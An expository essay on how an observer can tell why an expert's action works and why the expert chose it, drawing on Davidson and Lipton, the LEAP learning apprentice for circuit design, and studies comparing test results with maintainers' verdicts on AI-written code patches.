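# Explaining Why an Expert's Action Works and Why the Expert Chose It

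## Three questions about an expert's action

When an expert's action works, an observer can try to explain why it works and why the expert chose it over other actions that would have worked. For example, a circuit designer may need a small circuit on a chip whose output is on exactly when both of its inputs are on. One option is a NAND gate, whose output is off only when both inputs are on, followed by an inverter, which flips the result. Another is to invert each input and feed the results into a NOR gate, whose output is on only when both of its inputs are off. The two circuits give the same output for all four possible combinations of inputs. The designer considers the NOR version but draws the NAND version.

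An observer can ask whether the circuit works, whether it is better than the alternative by some stated measure, and whether the designer chose it for that reason. Checking the four input combinations answers only the first question. The second requires a measure, and transistor count is an obvious one. In CMOS, the usual way of building logic on a chip, an inverter takes two transistors and a two-input NAND or NOR gate takes four, so the NAND version uses six and the NOR version eight. By that measure, the designer's NAND version is better. But nothing so far shows that the designer was counting transistors. The designer may have cared more about speed, or wanted the circuit to resemble the neighbouring block so that a colleague could read the drawing more easily, or learned the NAND version first and never had a reason to drop it.

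*LEAP* (Mitchell, Mahadevan and Steinberg, 1985) also dealt with chip design. It proposed the learning apprentice, a program that assists an expert and learns new rules from the steps the expert takes in normal use. The aim was to avoid the "knowledge-acquisition bottleneck", the labour of writing down enough correct expert knowledge for a program to perform well. A demonstration is a recorded step or sequence of steps. The program interprets a demonstration using a domain theory, the facts and rules from which it can prove that a step achieves its purpose. For the circuit above, the domain theory would have to cover how NAND gates, NOR gates and inverters behave. It would include transistor counts or drawing habits only if somebody had added them.

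The comparison between designs requires two more terms. A criterion is a way in which correct steps differ that an expert may care about, such as chip area, power, delay or plain style. The option set consists of the alternatives the observer assumes the expert chose from. The story of the designer gives two options, but a real demonstration seldom lists the alternatives.

### A hand of Hearts

A card game shows that the three questions are distinct. *Explanation-Based Learning*, Thomas Ellman's 1989 survey of programs that generalize from single examples, describes a student looking over a teacher's shoulder during a game of Hearts. Players must follow the suit of the first card if they can, the highest card in that suit takes the trick, and whoever takes the trick gets a point for every heart in it. In the simplest version, the only aim is to avoid points. Another player leads the eight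 of hearts. The teacher holds the queen, seven, four and two of hearts, and plays the seven.

If the purpose is to lose this trick, the rules of the game are enough to prove that the seven works. The four and the two would have worked as well. Ellman's student also reasons that high cards are dangerous in later tricks, so it is better to get rid of them when this is safe. By that measure, the seven is the best card in the hand because it is the highest heart certain to lose, and the two would have been a poor choice even though it would also have lost the trick. The teacher may still have played the seven for another reason, perhaps because it was nearest the thumb or because it made a neater lesson for a beginner who was watching.

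The student then forms a rule to play the highest legal card sure to lose whenever a trick contains hearts. The rule omits the trick number and the scores because the explanation did not use them. In a later trick, spades are led and the student, holding the ace, eight and four of spades, plays the eight. This is sensible, but it is less clear that the teacher would play the same card, because the student already believed in shedding high cards and used that belief to interpret the teacher's seven. A student who knew only the rules of the game could have proved that the seven loses the trick, but could not have explained why the teacher kept the four.

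### Having a reason and acting for it

Philosophers of action distinguish justifying reasons from motivating reasons. A justifying reason, which philosophers more often call a "normative reason", is a fact that counts in favour of an action, whether or not the agent acted on it. A motivating reason is the consideration for which the agent acted. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) illustrates the difference with a Chancellor who introduces a tax on sugary drinks. That the tax will reduce child obesity is a justifying reason, and it may also be the Chancellor's motivating reason. But a corrupt Chancellor might introduce the tax because it will benefit her husband's low-sugar drinks company. The tax would be just as justified, and nobody could tell her motive from reading the statute.

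The two can differ even without corruption. The same entry discusses Captain Sullenberger, who landed an Airbus without loss of life after it had lost all engine thrust. The threat to life was plainly a justifying reason for what he did, but he said afterwards that he had not been thinking about it and suggested that doing so would have been a distraction. People can be wrong about their own reasons, but if Sullenberger was right about his, an observer would have been wrong to assume that the weightiest reason for the landing was also the one in his mind.

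A motivating reason can also be false. Othello kills Desdemona because he believes she has been unfaithful. She has not, so her supposed infidelity cannot justify anything. Similarly, the circuit designer might misread a data sheet and choose the NAND version in the mistaken belief that it saves power. The circuit would still work and use fewer transistors, but an observer who thought the designer chose it to save transistors would be wrong about the designer's reason.

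The classic treatment of the problem is "Actions, Reasons, and Causes", a 1963 paper by the American philosopher Donald Davidson, reprinted in *Essays on Actions and Events* (Davidson, 2001). Davidson argued that to explain an action by the agent's reason, "we must indicate what it was about the action that appealed". More exactly, the agent must have a favourable attitude towards actions with a certain property, and must believe that this action, under a certain description, has that property. In the designer's case, the property could be a low transistor count or a likeness to the block next door. An observer who asks which criterion mattered is asking for this property.

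The phrase "under a certain description" is there because one action has many descriptions. In Davidson's example, someone flips a switch, turns on the light, illuminates the room and, without knowing it, alerts a prowler, all in one action. Wanting the light on is a reason for flipping the switch but not for alerting the prowler. Drawing the NAND circuit can likewise be described as using six transistors, matching the neighbouring block or doing the same as last week. A demonstration records the act but not which description attracted the designer.

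An observer who finds out which reasons the expert had may still not know why the expert acted. Davidson's best-known point is that a person can have a reason for an action and perform it, "and yet this reason not be the reason why he did it". The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the example of someone who has two reasons to hoover early in the morning: there will be no time later, and the noise will annoy an inconsiderate neighbour. That person may act on both reasons, or may be aware of both and act on only one. Davidson uses a case borrowed from the philosopher A. I. Melden, in which a driver approaching a turn knows that he ought to signal and that raising an arm is the way to do it, and raises his arm. His reason for signalling seems to explain the action completely, but he could have been waving to a friend.

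Davidson thought the missing ingredient was causation, so that the reason for which someone acts is the one that caused the action. When he published this view, many philosophers were convinced that reasons could not cause anything. *Reasons, actions, and the will*, a later history of the debate, gives Davidson most of the credit for overturning that consensus. The causal view has its own problems, and Davidson found some of them himself. In his lecture notes *Davidson's "Actions, Reasons, and Causes"*, Jeff Speaks (2004) quotes Davidson's later example of a climber who wants to be rid of the weight of another man on the rope and knows that loosening his grip would do it. The thought so unnerves the climber that his grip loosens. His want and belief caused the movement, yet he never chose to let go. So the reason has to cause the action in the right way, and it is hard to say what that way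 is.

Davidson's main argument for the view that reasons cause actions was that no other account made sense of the "because" in "she did it because she had this reason". Mihnea Capraru, in *Why are people often rational?*, calls that argument faulty, since opponents of the causal view have now explained the "because" in more than one way. Capraru instead defends the view by arguing that people often do what they have reason to do, which would be an astonishing coincidence if their reasons had no causal part in what they did.

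An observer of experts can probably leave this dispute open, because both sides are trying to explain the difference between having a reason and acting for it. But the causal view does suggest a practical test. If transistor count caused the designer's choice, changing the counts should change the choice. Suppose the neighbouring block already supplies both inputs inverted. A single NOR gate then does the job with four transistors, while the NAND version still needs six. A designer who was economizing on transistors should switch, while one who draws NAND gates out of habit should not. The test can mislead, since somebody who hoovers early for two reasons, each sufficient on its own, will still do so if either one disappears.

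### Why this rather than that

The proof that the NAND circuit works doesn't help explain why the designer preferred it, and the philosophy of explanation accounts for this. In *Making a Difference*, the philosopher Peter Lipton pointed out that many why-questions have the form "Why this rather than that?" The "that" is the foil, the thing that might have happened but did not. The right answer may change with the foil. In Lipton's example, a drought may explain why India has a famine this year rather than in other years, but it does not explain why the famine is in India rather than in other countries that had the same drought. The explanation for that may be that the Indian government failed to build up food reserves.

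Speakers often signal the foil by stress. "Why did the designer draw the *NAND* version?" is a question about the rejected circuit, while "Why did the *designer* draw it?" might be about why the trainee did not. Christopher Hitchcock, in *The role of contrast in causal and explanatory claims*, traces two separate literatures on such stress, one following Fred Dretske's 1977 work on causal claims and the other following Bas van Fraassen's 1980 work on why-questions. In the chapter *Empiricism and Scientific Methodology*, van Fraassen concluded that the word "explains" is "radically context-dependent".

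The philosopher David Lewis proposed that an answer fits its foil when it cites a cause of what happened that would not have been a cause of the foil, had the foil happened instead. His example was his own visit to Monash University rather than Oxford in 1979. The invitation from Monash explains the choice, but his wish to be among good friends does not, because he had good friends in both places. Lipton agreed about both causes but found a problem with the rule. If Oxford had also invited Lewis, the Monash invitation would no longer explain the choice, but it would still pass Lewis's test, since an invitation to Monash would not have caused a trip to Oxford. Lipton therefore required an actual difference, meaning a cause of what happened with nothing corresponding to it on the side of the foil.

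By Lipton's standard, correctness cannot explain why the designer drew the NAND version rather than the NOR version, because both compute the right function. Correctness would explain choosing the NAND version over a broken circuit. The NAND version uses six transistors and the NOR version eight, which could explain the choice between them. Transistor count could not explain a choice between two NAND versions with wider and narrower transistors, because both use six, so an observer would have to consider speed or area.

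Lipton acknowledged that this account is incomplete. What happened and the foil seldom differ in only one way, and a fuller theory would have to cover cases in which several differences favor the same outcome or different ones. Experts' choices are nearly always like this. Two circuits that differ in transistor count usually differ in delay and layout as well, so an observer who finds one difference has a possible reason for the designer's choice but can't be sure it is the actual one.

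People also tend to leave the foil unsaid, so listeners usually have to infer it from context, as Besch and Gerstenberg (2026) observe in *Why Someone Asked ‘Why’*. They gave participants short stories and asked which foil the person asking "why" had in mind, how strongly the participants had expected each alternative, and how close each was to what happened. Someone watching an expert must similarly infer which alternatives the expert was weighing. If the designer never considered the NOR version and was deciding how wide to make the transistors, the saving of two transistors does not explain that decision.

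### Who needs the expert's own reason

The expert's own reason for an action matters to anyone who wants a learner to choose as the expert would in a situation the expert has not demonstrated. Many others don't need it. Someone who only wants a working chip can stop once the circuit passes its check, and a buyer who cares about transistor count can count transistors. A program that copies an expert may not need reasons either, as long as it meets the same situations again.

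In the card game Hearts, a single demonstration may not reveal a teacher's goal. Suppose two teachers both like to shed high cards, but one wants to avoid points and the other wants to avoid taking tricks at all, because whoever takes a trick has to lead the next one. Faced with the eight of hearts, both play the seven rather than the four. In a later trick, clubs are led and no hearts fall. The teacher plays last, holding the ace and three of clubs, and the highest club on the table is the nine. The teacher who is avoiding points plays the ace, because the trick has no points and this gets rid of a dangerous card, while the teacher who is avoiding tricks plays the three. A student who has seen only the seven of hearts can prove that it was a losing card and explain why it was better than the four, but still doesn't know which club this teacher would play.

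## Proving that the expert's step works

LEAP used verification, which means proving or testing that a step meets its specification, to find out whether an expert's step works. It learned from people using VEXED, a circuit-design program from the same group at Rutgers University. Steinberg (1987), who co-authored LEAP, describes a typical session. The user enters the specification of a module, a piece of the circuit that still needs designing, and VEXED lists its rules for breaking that module into smaller pieces. For one bit of a content-addressable memory, which finds stored data by matching its contents, VEXED listed eight rules. Under one of them, a module whose output depends on an earlier input can be built from a memory that holds the earlier value and a second module that computes the output from that value. The user can pick a rule for VEXED to carry out, or ignore the list and draw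 the circuit by hand.

LEAP learns when the user draws by hand. It takes the specification and the drawing as a single example, tries to prove that the drawing meets the specification, and turns the proof into a new rule for VEXED. By 1987 VEXED had about 50 rules, and Steinberg estimated that a version useful to working designers would need fewer than 1,000, which is still a lot for somebody to write.

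### The NOR-gate example

Mitchell and colleagues illustrated the method with a module that has four inputs, a, b, c and d. Its output should be on when at least one of a and b is on and at least one of c and d is on:

(a or b) and (c or d)

VEXED can suggest the obvious circuit, which has an OR gate for a and b, another OR gate for c and d, and an AND gate to combine their outputs. The user draws three NOR gates instead. One takes a and b, one takes c and d, and the last takes the outputs of the other two.

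Someone could check this circuit by trying all 16 combinations of inputs, and would find that the output is on for the nine it should be on for. But a table of 16 results gives no clue to what else the same idea would work for. An algebraic proof does. A NOR gate computes "not (p or q)", so the output of the user's circuit is:

not (not (a or b) or not (c or d))

By De Morgan's law, "not (p or q)" is the same as "(not p) and (not q)". Applying the law to the last gate gives:

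(not not (a or b)) and (not not (c or d))

The double negations cancel, which leaves the specification.

The reasoning can also run backwards, from what the output must be to what the inputs must be. VEXED had a component called CRITTER for this. If p and q are the two wires into the last NOR gate, the gate's output is "(not p) and (not q)", which matches the specification if "not p" is "a or b" and "not q" is "c or d". So p has to be "not (a or b)" and q has to be "not (c or d)". Two NOR gates produce these if one has inputs a and b and the other has inputs c and d. This turns the requirement on the output into a requirement on the four input wires, which the user's drawing satisfies.

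CRITTER did all this by substituting symbols and simplifying the result, and it was slow. Steinberg reports that it took five to ten minutes after each design step for a circuit of about 20 modules.

### From one circuit to a general rule

The proof covers only one circuit. LEAP used explanation-based learning to get a rule from it. This method proves why one example works and then keeps only the features the proof used. *Explanation-Based Generalization* (Mitchell, Keller and Kedar-Cabelli, 1986) sets out the general procedure and illustrates it with a program that learns when it is safe to stack one object on another. The program starts with the definition that stacking is safe if the lower object is not fragile or the upper one is lighter. It also has one example, a red box with a volume of 1 and a density of 0.1 on a blue end table. Its domain theory includes the rule that weight is volume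 times density, and a default weight of 5 for end tables.

The program begins by proving that the example fits the definition. The box weighs 0.1 and the table 5, so the box is lighter and safe to stack on the table. The proof uses the box's volume and density and the fact that the lower object is an end table. The program discards each object's colour and owner because the proof doesn't use them.

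The program then replaces the particular values with general conditions, since a rule about boxes with a volume of exactly 1 would not be much use. It works back through the proof from the conclusion, finding conditions that are enough to make each step valid. Under the resulting rule, anything is safe to stack on an end table if its volume times its density is less than 5.

This rule gives only a sufficient condition. Under the original definition, a heavy object on a sturdy workbench would also be safe because the workbench is not fragile, but the rule does not cover this case, since the proof did not use fragility. The rule must also be stated in terms that are easy to check, such as volume and density. Otherwise, the program could return the original definition and learn nothing.

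The same procedure works on the NOR circuit. Besides a formula, a VEXED specification gives each signal's type, such as Boolean, the encoding that fixes which voltage stands for which value, and timing details. The proof requires the signals to be Boolean, but it doesn't use when a particular input arrives or how long it lasts, so the procedure drops those details.

The proof has to keep the encoding, meaning which voltage stands for "true", because the function a circuit computes depends on it. In Steinberg's memory cell, a low voltage on the output stands for "true". If a low voltage stood for "true" on every wire of the NOR circuit, each NOR gate would behave as a NAND gate, and the circuit would compute "(a and b) or (c and d)", which is the wrong function.

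The general rule also leaves out the two ORs in the specification, because De Morgan's law applies to the last gate whatever Boolean expressions are inside the brackets. Under this rule, a module that must compute "f and g", where f and g are any two Boolean functions, can be built from a NOR gate fed by one module that computes "not f" and another that computes "not g". VEXED can then design those two smaller modules with its other rules. In the original example, both are NOR gates.

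The rule comes from a single drawing, but unlike a guess based on a few similar examples, it has a proof. LEAP was still under development in 1985, and in 1987 Steinberg described its first version as "almost completed". The NOR example therefore explains how the method works but is not evidence of how well LEAP did with real users.

### What the proof leaves out

The user's circuit and the one VEXED could suggest are both correct steps, meaning that they meet the specification, whether or not anyone would prefer them. But the user's circuit is considerably smaller. In standard static CMOS, every simple gate inverts, so an OR gate is built as a NOR gate followed by an inverter. This takes six transistors, as does the designer's AND circuit in the previous section. VEXED's circuit, with two ORs and an AND, therefore takes 18 transistors, while the user's three NOR gates take 12.

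A circuit smaller than either of these uses a compound gate. In CMOS, a compound gate does the work of several simple gates in one stage, with two transistors for each input. An or-and-invert gate computes "not ((a or b) and (c or d))" with eight transistors, and an inverter after it removes the "not" with two more, for a total of 10.

The same kind of proof shows that all three circuits meet the specification. The AND/OR circuit matches it directly, the proof for the compound gate cancels one double negation, and the proof for the NOR circuit also uses De Morgan's law. None of these proofs includes a transistor count, so a program that has only the proofs cannot distinguish a circuit with 18 transistors from one with 10.

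VEXED's rules were mostly for NMOS, an older technology in which a gate needs one transistor per input plus one as a load. The totals in NMOS are 15, 9 and 7, so the order is the same. But an NMOS designer might well pick NOR gates for a reason that a CMOS designer would not have, even though the algebra would be identical. In NMOS, a NOR gate's input transistors sit side by side, while a NAND gate's sit in series and have to be wider to pull the output low enough. In CMOS, the NOR gate has the awkward arrangement because it puts the slower p-type transistors in series.

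The general rule also leaves out the condition that made the NOR circuit attractive. The circuit is small because the specification contains two ORs. The last NOR gate takes "not (a or b)" and "not (c or d)" as inputs, and in CMOS these use fewer transistors than "a or b" and "c or d" because they need no inverters. The proof did not depend on the ORs, so LEAP's rule does not mention them and also applies to specifications without them. The table gives CMOS transistor counts for three specifications that the rule covers.

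| Specification | AND and OR gates | LEAP's rule (last gate is a NOR) | One inverting gate and an inverter |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a or b) and (c or d) | 18 | 12 | 10 |
| a and (c or d) | 12 | 10 | 8 |
| a and b | 6 | 8 | 6 |

In the last row, LEAP's rule produces the NOR version that the designer in the previous section rejected. This circuit does work, as the rule implies. But someone who treated the rule as advice would be copying the expert's choice into a case where the most likely reason for that choice doesn't apply.

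Transistor count is only one criterion, though sometimes several criteria improve together. TU Delft's *Combinational Logic* (2010), a set of lecture slides, works through a similar function, "not ((a or (b and c)) and d)". A direct version uses 16 transistors, and a signal passes through up to five gates. Rearranging it with De Morgan's law reduces this to 14 transistors and at most three gates, and a single compound gate implements the function with eight transistors.

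In LEAP's example, the longest path is four gates in the AND/OR circuit and two in each of the others. The NOR circuit and the compound gate therefore tie on this rough measure of delay, and a better measure could favour either. Course notes from Harvey Mudd College recommend complex gates when there is a lot of logic and the output drives few other gates, and simple stages such as inverters and two-input gates when it drives many. Beyond a certain point, according to the notes, a complex gate is always slower than two stages of simpler ones, because part of the delay grows with the square of the number of transistors in series. The best circuit therefore depends partly on what the module is connected to, which the formula "(a or b) and (c or d)" doesn't specify.

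A criterion can be included in the proof by putting a limit in the specification. VEXED had a rule for replacing two inverters in a row with a plain wire, and Steinberg notes that this is allowed only if it doesn't break a timing constraint. If the specification includes a deadline, a circuit that is too slow is incorrect. But a circuit that barely meets the deadline still passes, just as one that meets it easily does.

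### When the theory is wrong

A proof also depends on the theory behind it. Mitchell and colleagues warned that an approximate theory can verify a faulty circuit.

Suppose the domain theory treats transistors as perfect switches. In a normal CMOS gate, p-type transistors, which conduct when their input is low, connect the output to the supply voltage. N-type transistors, which conduct when their input is high, connect it to ground. A designer could swap them, placing two n-type transistors in series between the supply and the output, and two p-type transistors in parallel between the output and ground. If the transistors were perfect switches, this would be an AND gate with four transistors, two fewer than the usual version.

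In practice, the gate works poorly. According to the TU Delft slides, an n-type transistor can't pull an output all the way up to the supply voltage, falling short by an amount called the threshold voltage. Similarly, a p-type transistor can't pull an output all the way down to ground. The gate's "on" voltage is therefore too low and its "off" voltage too high, which leaves less margin for noise and can keep the next gate from switching off properly.

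A program with the perfect-switch theory would verify this circuit and could then derive a general rule from it. If the program also favored circuits with fewer transistors, it would rank the bad gate above the sound one. An expert who refused to use the bad gate would then seem to prefer larger circuits for no reason, although the expert knew something that the theory left out.

A theory can also be too weak to prove that a good circuit works. This failure is easier to notice than the other one, since the program ends up without a proof. Dietterich, Flann and Wilkins mention in *A Summary of Machine Learning Papers From IJCAI-85* that a learning apprentice can interrupt the expert with questions when it has difficulty.

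### When a method can be used and when it should be

Mitchell and colleagues separated rules about when a method can be used from rules about when it should be used. The second kind, called control rules, are for choosing among several correct steps in a given situation. VEXED's rules were all of the first kind. Steinberg compares them to the legal moves in a game, and says they describe correct circuits but not necessarily "optimal or even preferred" ones.

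The separation matters when the program learns something new. Suppose VEXED knows only the AND/OR circuit, and somebody writes a single rule to cover both whether a method works and when to choose it: for an AND of two ORs, use two OR gates and an AND gate. If LEAP then learns the NOR method, the old rule becomes bad advice for anyone who wants a small circuit, and somebody has to rewrite it. The rule has to change again when the compound gate is added.

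If the rules for building a module are separate from the control rules for choosing among methods, two OR gates and an AND gate remain one way to build the module whatever else the program learns, because a method's correctness depends only on the method and the specification. A new method can still change which one is best, since that depends on the alternatives, but then only the control rules need revising.

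The separation also made LEAP's task easier. Steinberg says that general rules are relatively easy to infer from a user's drawings because the rules don't have to contain control information. If they did, LEAP would have had to work out from each drawing when the user would make the same choice again, and a proof of correctness can't show that.

The 1985 version of LEAP learned only rules for when a method can be used, though a later version also learned to rank alternatives. VEXED left the choice among methods to the user, which is reasonable if the user is an expert.

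Steinberg describes how students, rather than experts, used VEXED for a homework assignment in a chip-design class. About ten teams, mostly pairs, each designed one of three small circuits, roughly the size of a full adder, which adds two bits and a carry. Nearly all the teams finished, and the few that didn't had run into bugs in the program. But some of the circuits were "wildly sub-optimal", with many more transistors than they needed.

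This was a class assignment without a comparison group, and Steinberg gives no transistor counts, so it can't show how much of the waste came from VEXED. Steinberg suggests several causes. The students were inexperienced, and they complained that the rule descriptions were hard to follow. VEXED also showed how earlier decisions limited the current one, but not how each current option would limit later ones. Steinberg, a better designer who knew the rules well, made much better circuits with the same program, but only by thinking "very hard" and keeping an overall strategy in mind. Everyone had the same rules, so the main thing the students lacked was knowledge of which rule to choose, which VEXED didn't contain.

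### What an override reveals

LEAP's method produced some evidence about users' preferences, though the 1985 version didn't use it. When VEXED offers the AND/OR circuit and the user draws three NOR gates instead, the user has chosen one correct step over another. Mitchell and colleagues saw that such an override is evidence of what the user prefers. It is better evidence than most demonstrations provide, because the rejected alternative was on the screen, so the observer doesn't have to guess what it was.

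Still, a single override doesn't show why the user preferred the NOR circuit, because it has both fewer transistors and a shorter longest path than the AND/OR circuit. The override also gives no evidence about how the user judged the ten-transistor circuit, unless VEXED had offered that too. And some overrides may not be rejections, since a user who doesn't recognize a suggestion may draw a circuit by hand. The students in Steinberg's class had trouble working out what the rules on the list would do.

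## How often a working result is not the one an expert would choose

Open-source software projects record both whether a change works and whether an expert accepts it, which LEAP's designers would have found useful. Someone who wants to change a program submits a pull request, which contains the proposed change, or patch, and a description of it. Automated tests check whether the patch works, and the project's maintainers, who are responsible for the code, decide whether to merge it. Now that AI systems write many patches, researchers can count how often the test results and the maintainers' decisions differ.

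METR's *Research Update* (2025) was one of the first counts. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, gave 18 tasks from two large projects to Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The projects' own developers had taken 1.3 hours per task on average. The model didn't see the tests from the developers' original pull requests, and 38% of its attempts passed them. METR's researchers then read 15 of the patches and judged that none was ready to merge.

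Four of those 15 patches had passed every test. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, three had formatting or typing problems, and two had other faults such as brittle or verbose code. The main function was wrong in one of them. The researchers estimated that fixing these patches would take an average of 26 minutes each, about a third of the time the original task took. These are rough figures from four patches, and the people who judged the patches were not the projects' maintainers. Both projects also had stricter standards than most software needs.

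### Maintainers judge the patches

METR (2026) repeated the exercise with four maintainers of the Python projects scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest. They reviewed 296 AI-written patches for 95 issues from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark that scores a patch by running tests. The patches came from five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025, the newest being Claude Sonnet 4.5. METR didn't tell the maintainers who had written each patch. It also asked them to overlook missing tests, which made the review easier to pass.

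METR also included 47 patches by human developers that the projects had already merged, and the maintainers accepted only 68% of them. So whether an expert rejects a patch depends partly on which expert reviews it and when. On average, the maintainers rated the human patches as 90% of the way to being mergeable, which suggests that the disagreement was mostly about finishing touches.

To allow for this, METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with 34% of its patches accepted would get an adjusted score of 50%. After this adjustment, the models still scored 24 percentage points lower with maintainers than with the automated tests, and roughly half of the patches that passed the tests would not have been merged. Without the adjustment, the gap was 35 points.

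The 68% is uncertain because it is based on 47 patches. The true figure could plausibly be as low as 55%, and METR's margins of error don't include this uncertainty. But even at 55%, a rough calculation from METR's averages gives a gap of about 16 points. The gap also varied between projects, from 18 points for scikit-learn to 43 for pytest.

The maintainers rejected each patch mainly because it didn't properly fix the problem, it broke other code, or its code was of poor quality. Only a rejection for quality is clearly a case of a correct step that the expert would not choose. In the other two cases, the patch was wrong and the tests missed it. The mix of failures varied by model. Compared with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4 had fewer patches that failed the tests and more that failed only on quality, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 mostly improved on quality.

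The models had one attempt each, while a human contributor would normally revise a patch after a maintainer's comments. METR therefore doesn't treat the gap as a limit on what the models could do and thinks better prompting could remove many of the faults.

### A reviewer's demand as a separate test

METR's gap includes both faulty patches and unwanted ones. *SWE-Gate* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) separated the two by giving each task one set of tests for the fix and another for a reviewer's demand. In one source case, a contributor to the Python library Pydantic wanted to let users leave certain extra fields out of the output. The first version worked, but it changed a public interface that other people's code relied on. A reviewer asked for a new optional parameter instead, and the contributor added it.

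The researchers used a language model to collect demands like this from real reviews. They applied each one to suitable places in other projects, and for each place they introduced a bug and wrote two reference repairs. Both repairs fixed the bug but only one met the demand, which showed that the bug could be fixed with or without meeting it. This produced 303 tasks in 75 Python projects.

Four models made 644 repairs that fixed the bug, but 221 of them (34%) violated the reviewer's demand even though the instructions stated it. The researchers also ran the same tasks without stating the demand.

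| Model | Working repairs that broke an unstated demand | Working repairs that broke a stated demand |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 45.4% | 29.5% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 49.3% | 35.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 45.8% | 35.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 79.2% | 53.6% |

GPT-5.5 was better than the next two models at meeting stated demands, but hardly better at meeting unstated ones. Each model ran each task only once, so small differences mean little. Still, being better at fixing bugs apparently doesn't by itself bring a model much closer to what a reviewer wants.

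All four models fixed fewer bugs when told they had to meet the demand, with GPT-5.4-mini falling from 71.6% to 61.7%. But the number of repairs that passed both sets of tests rose from 360 to 423.

The 34% does not estimate how often maintainers would refuse working patches, because He and colleagues deliberately built tasks in which a natural repair could break the demand. They also kept only demands that a program could test. Before building any tasks, they discarded requests about naming, formatting and documentation, and anything too vague to verify.

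### Whether the gap is closing

The newest model in METR's data is now more than a year old, and the data showed no clear trend. Across all five models, scores from maintainers rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than scores from tests. When METR counted only models that had been the best available at their release, the difference fell to 4.1 points a year, with a standard error of 12.1.

More recent figures for AI patches in general are encouraging. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) estimated the probability that a project would merge a pull request from an AI agent at 84.3% for Claude and 73.5% for OpenAI's Codex. Miguel de Icaza, who maintains the terminal library SwiftTerm, estimates that AI has some part in about 80% of the pull requests he receives. In *What Maintaining SwiftTerm Taught Me About AI Contributions* (2026), he describes AI fixes going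 from "flat-out wrong" to roughly right within a year. But people may have steered or corrected these patches before anyone merged them, so the figures aren't comparable with METR's single attempts.

FrontierCode, from Cognition, a company that sells a coding agent, is probably the hardest current test of whether a patch is fit to merge. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than 20 open-source developers wrote tasks for projects they maintain, spending over 40 hours on each task. The developers also wrote the grading criteria and marked some as blockers, meaning they would refuse any patch that failed one. A patch that fails a blocker scores zero, and any other patch gets a weighted score for the criteria it meets.

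Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), published in October, has harder tasks than the previous version. Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest score, 45.5%, compared with its 54.6% on the previous version. The scores combine correctness with quality, so they show that models still fall well short, but not how much of the shortfall comes from patches that work but lose points on quality.

The developers also had trouble meeting their own standards. In 80% of the tasks in version 2.0, the reference solution differs from the change the project originally merged. Closer checking often found overlooked edge cases, and in one instance a security vulnerability. This fits METR's finding that maintainers rejected about a third of the human patches their projects had already accepted.

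### Proofs that reviewers send back

Mathlib is a shared library of mathematics written for the proof checker Lean. If Lean accepts a proof, the proof is correct, but Mathlib's reviewers still decide whether to merge it. They ask whether the result is general enough, fits with the rest of the library and follows its conventions. When reviewers reject working code in ordinary software, a critic can always say that the tests were too weak, but that is harder to argue for Mathlib. Review is the main limit on the library's growth, with about 300 pull requests waiting and a median wait of around two weeks.

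*MathlibPR* (Xie, Liu and Zhang, 2026) contains 15,895 versions of contributions to Mathlib that passed Lean's checks. Reviewers accepted 11,409 of these. The other 4,486 were either revised before acceptance or never merged. In 3,687 cases, the collection has both an earlier version that passed and the version that reviewers finally accepted, so the contributor changed something that already worked.

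Those counts depend on how the researchers chose the sample and can't be read as a rejection rate. A contributor may also have revised a proof without being asked, or abandoned it for lack of time. But the counts do show that, even in mathematics, work is often revised or abandoned after it passes a complete check of correctness.

The researchers then asked AI systems to predict which versions were ready to merge. Codex, running GPT-5.4 and able to read the surrounding library, called nearly every version ready. It was right about 92% of the accepted versions but only 12% of the others. DeepSeek's smaller open model, shown two versions of the same contribution, scored the accepted one higher 51% of the time (counting ties as half), about the same as guessing. No human experts took the same test, so some of the difficulty may lie in the task itself, because a reviewer's objection can depend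 on discussion that isn't in the code.

### Circuits and chess moves

Hardware designers can measure much of what LEAP's proofs left out. RTLLM, a 2023 benchmark for AI-written circuit descriptions, uses a simulator to check that a design works, then compares its power, delay and area with those of an engineer's reference design. A working design that is worse on all three is worse than the reference however they are weighted. But if the design is smaller and slower, someone has to decide how much speed to give up for the smaller area. The engineer who wrote the reference made that decision for one set of circumstances, and a comparison with the reference applies the same decision to all circumstances.

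Chess has the advantage that the rules determine which moves are available, and a strong engine such as Stockfish can score each one. If people chose the best available move, the engine would predict their moves well.

In 2020, researchers introduced Maia, a set of nine neural networks trained to predict the next move in chess games between people on the website Lichess. Each network was trained on players in a different rating band. At their best, the networks predicted the move a little more than half the time, more often than the chess engines Stockfish and Leela did, even though both engines play far better than those players. Each network also tended to do best with players near the level it was trained on, so the likely move depends on the player as well as the position.

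This gap differs from the one in software because a maintainer who refuses a working patch has seen it, while a chess player who doesn't play the engine's move may never have noticed it. Most of the players were amateurs, and many of their moves were mistakes. Maia's advantage therefore shows that predicting a person's move takes more than knowing the best one, but it doesn't show that the person had a good reason for playing a different move.

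### Would better tests close the gap?

One objection is that all these gaps come from incomplete specifications. If a maintainer wants old code to keep working, the specification should require it. A patch that breaks old code would then fail, and the gap would disappear.

Programs can check many of the grounds on which reviewers reject patches. He et al. turned 303 reviewers' demands into tests, and FrontierCode uses programs to check several things that usually require a reviewer. For instance, it checks whether a patch comes with useful tests by running them on the old, broken code, where they should fail. The table sorts the grounds for rejection in these studies by how far a machine could check them.

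| Ground for rejection | Could a fixed test catch it? |
|---|---|
| The same bug remains in a related piece of code | Yes, by testing that code |
| The patch changes an interface that older programs use | Yes, by running code written for the old interface |
| An error message omits the data type that caused the error | Yes, by reading the message |
| The patch's own tests don't detect the bug | Yes, by running them on the unfixed code |
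| The patch changes unrelated parts of the project | Partly, by limiting which files and how many lines may change |
| The code works but relies on an assumption that may later fail | Not by running it today, though a program could search for a known pattern |
| The documentation is unclear, or a theorem isn't general enough | No, someone has to judge |

FrontierCode has an example of the second-to-last row. The task was to write a helper function that prints warnings to the error stream and to use it for every warning in a C++ program. When a warning had several lines, Claude Opus 4.8 consistently sent the first line through the helper and wrote the rest directly to the error stream. The output was identical to that of the version the maintainer wanted, but if somebody later changed where the helper sends warnings, only the first line would go to the new place. The maintainer had made this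 problem a blocker, but no test of the program's current output could catch it.

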